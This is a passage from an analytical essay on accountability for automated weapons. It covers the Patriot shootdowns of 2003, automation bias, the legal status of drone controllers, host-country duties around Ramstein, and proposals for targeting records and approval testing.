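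In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The driver wasn't doing her job, which is a fair reply to Elish because an operator can be in a crumple zone and also be at fault. Removing all blame from operators would be a mistake, since it would give them less reason to be careful. Investigators could instead ask whether most well-trained people with the same screen and the same amount of time would have noticed the error. The operator is at fault if most would have, but if few would have, most of the responsibility belongs with whoever designed the job.

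Both an F-22 pilot and a controller in a command center can be blamed for a weapon release they had little control over. A junior controller has less standing to resist a general, but the risk is probably greater for the pilot, because the pilot is usually alone and has less time to decide.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The closest real precedent for supervising automated weapons from the ground is the use of the Patriot, an American air defense system, in the invasion of Iraq. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its software classifies them. From a van nearby, the crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically unless somebody stops it.

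On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were defending themselves.

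The British board of inquiry found several contributing causes besides the Tornado's equipment. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The battery's crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. Much of the battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew had no direct link to battalion headquarters and its wider picture of the airspace.

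Two days after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot found that a Patriot radar had locked onto the jet. The pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White. The system had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

In his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that this time an officer at a headquarters ordered the launchers made ready while deciding what to do about the apparent missile. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without a separate order to shoot. The F/A-18 was lost even though the battery had the kind of link to a higher command post that might have saved the Tornado.

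The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The panel wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

A system that is nearly always right can still be dangerous when friendly sorties far outnumber real missiles. Suppose the software mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms. With nine real missiles, almost a third of all the alarms would be false, so a crew could not safely trust every alarm even though the software was right about 99.99 percent of friendly sorties.

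John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, described the crews' trust in the system as unwarranted and uncritical. Psychologists call this overtrust, or automation bias. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice or instructions don't reliably overcome it. They found that it affects teams too, which weakens the argument that a command center is safer because more people are watching.

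There is no public record of the army punishing anyone for the deaths of the three airmen. This could be fair, because the crews did roughly what they had been trained to do. But the people who wrote the classification rules and designed the training didn't publicly answer for that work either. If Elish's theory always held, the crews would have taken the blame. Instead, responsibility was spread so widely that nobody held it, which is what critics of command-center control fear.

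The Patriot cases are strong evidence that a person on the ground, with no aircraft to fly, can still fail to correct a machine. They are weaker evidence against distant command centers, because the crews were beside their launchers and, like fighter pilots, thought a missile might be about to hit them. A controller in another country has less reason to fire in self-defense and might be more willing to wait. Verney and Vinçotte see no evident ethical problem with supervision and a veto when the AI is trusted and reliable, but the Patriot crews also thought their system was reliable.

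### Is the controller a lawful target?

A controller thousands of miles from the fighting is still taking part in it. Under the law of war, an enemy may attack a military object if it contributes to the fighting and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. A drone command center meets that test. Members of the armed forces are generally lawful targets too, even off duty, so an air force controller in Nevada could be one while driving home.

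Civilians are normally protected from attack, but they lose that protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A company employee who sent a drone to attack an enemy jet would almost certainly lose that protection. Air forces that rely on contractors to run drones need to keep the contractors out of decisions to attack, or tell them that they risk losing their protection.

Protecting civilians near a control site is a harder problem. An enemy that attacks the site has to avoid excessive harm to them, and the defender is supposed to keep military sites away from crowded areas where feasible. The air force's portable ground posts are small enough to fit almost anywhere, including in a civilian airport or an office building. Hiding them there might protect the controllers, but it would put everyone else there at risk. A fighter in the air doesn't cause this problem, although its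 home base may.

### What a host country owes

Command-center control may also involve countries that aren't fighting. American drone crews have long relied on a satellite relay station at Ramstein Air Base in Germany, which connects to the United States by cable.

Two Yemeni men sued the German government after relatives died in an American drone strike in Yemen in 2012. They wanted Germany to do more to stop the United States from using Ramstein Air Base for unlawful strikes. A German appeals court partly agreed in 2019, but a higher court reversed that decision in 2020.

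On July 15, 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the men's complaint but accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from another country's strikes. The duty applies if the strikes have a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious danger that the other country is systematically violating international law. The complaint failed because the court didn't find such a danger. It gave the government considerable room to judge whether the American view of the law was reasonable.

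The ruling leaves the United States free to keep using Ramstein, but it creates a risk for future drone operations. If evidence showed that drone wingmen repeatedly hit civilians because of a known software fault, people could bring a stronger case against a country that hosted the relay or the controllers. The host would probably want to see the American records before deciding what to do. A pilot who controls a drone by direct radio doesn't need a relay in another country, so cockpit control avoids much of this risk unless the fighter itself takes off from a host country.

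A 1907 Hague convention bars neutral countries from letting a country at war set up a radio station on their territory to communicate with its forces, but doesn't require them to stop it from using public telegraph cables. Lawyers could dispute how those rules apply to satellite dishes and fiber-optic networks. A host country can face attack before they settle the question, as Iran's missile strikes on American sites in the Gulf have shown.

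### Records and rules

Good records would settle part of the dispute. For every shot, the air force should store the drone's sensor data, the software's classification and confidence, and the threshold with the name of whoever set it. It should also store what appeared on the controller's screen and how long the controller looked at it before approving. Without those two records, investigators can't tell a careless controller from one who had too little time or information to judge the shot. The drone may not survive, so it should transmit the most important data for storage elsewhere when the link allows.

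The Senate committee's draft covers the targeting data and logic, but it would be more useful if it also clearly covered handovers. In the hypothetical engagement, the error came from the word "hostile", and only a recording of the conversation would show that the first controller had never confirmed it.

The air force could also test whether human approval catches bad recommendations. In a simulator, the software would recommend some shots at airliners or friendly jets, and testers would count how many of these pilots and ground controllers rejected without being told which ones were bad. If ground controllers rejected 80 percent and pilots 60 percent, testers would need about 80 bad recommendations for each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If one recommendation in ten were bad, each group would need to review about 800 in total. Bad recommendations should be rare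 in some runs, because people check less carefully when the software is nearly always right.

Commanders could use the results to set a minimum time for deciding. If pilots catch most errors when they have thirty seconds and hardly any when they have five, a five-second approval isn't much of a safeguard. The air force could then forbid shots approved that quickly except in defense of an aircraft under attack, or acknowledge that the software is making the decision and put the drone through the senior review. Approvals that remain valid after the link is lost need separate limits, as described earlier.

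Someone should also take formal responsibility for the decisions made before takeoff. A named officer could approve the software's thresholds for each mission after seeing its known error rates, and a senior official at the manufacturer could certify those rates. Investigators would then have people to question besides the pilot.

Finally, the air force could make it easier to stop a shot than to approve one. Only the person with engagement authority could tell the drone to fire, but several people, including a previous controller and the command center, could tell it not to. The ground controller who found the cargo plane's flight plan could then have stopped the missile without going through the pilot. But an enemy with a stolen key could stop valid attacks, and a cautious headquarters might cancel shots the pilot needs to survive. The air force would have to record who stopped each shot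 and why, so that anyone who wrongly stops one also answers for it.
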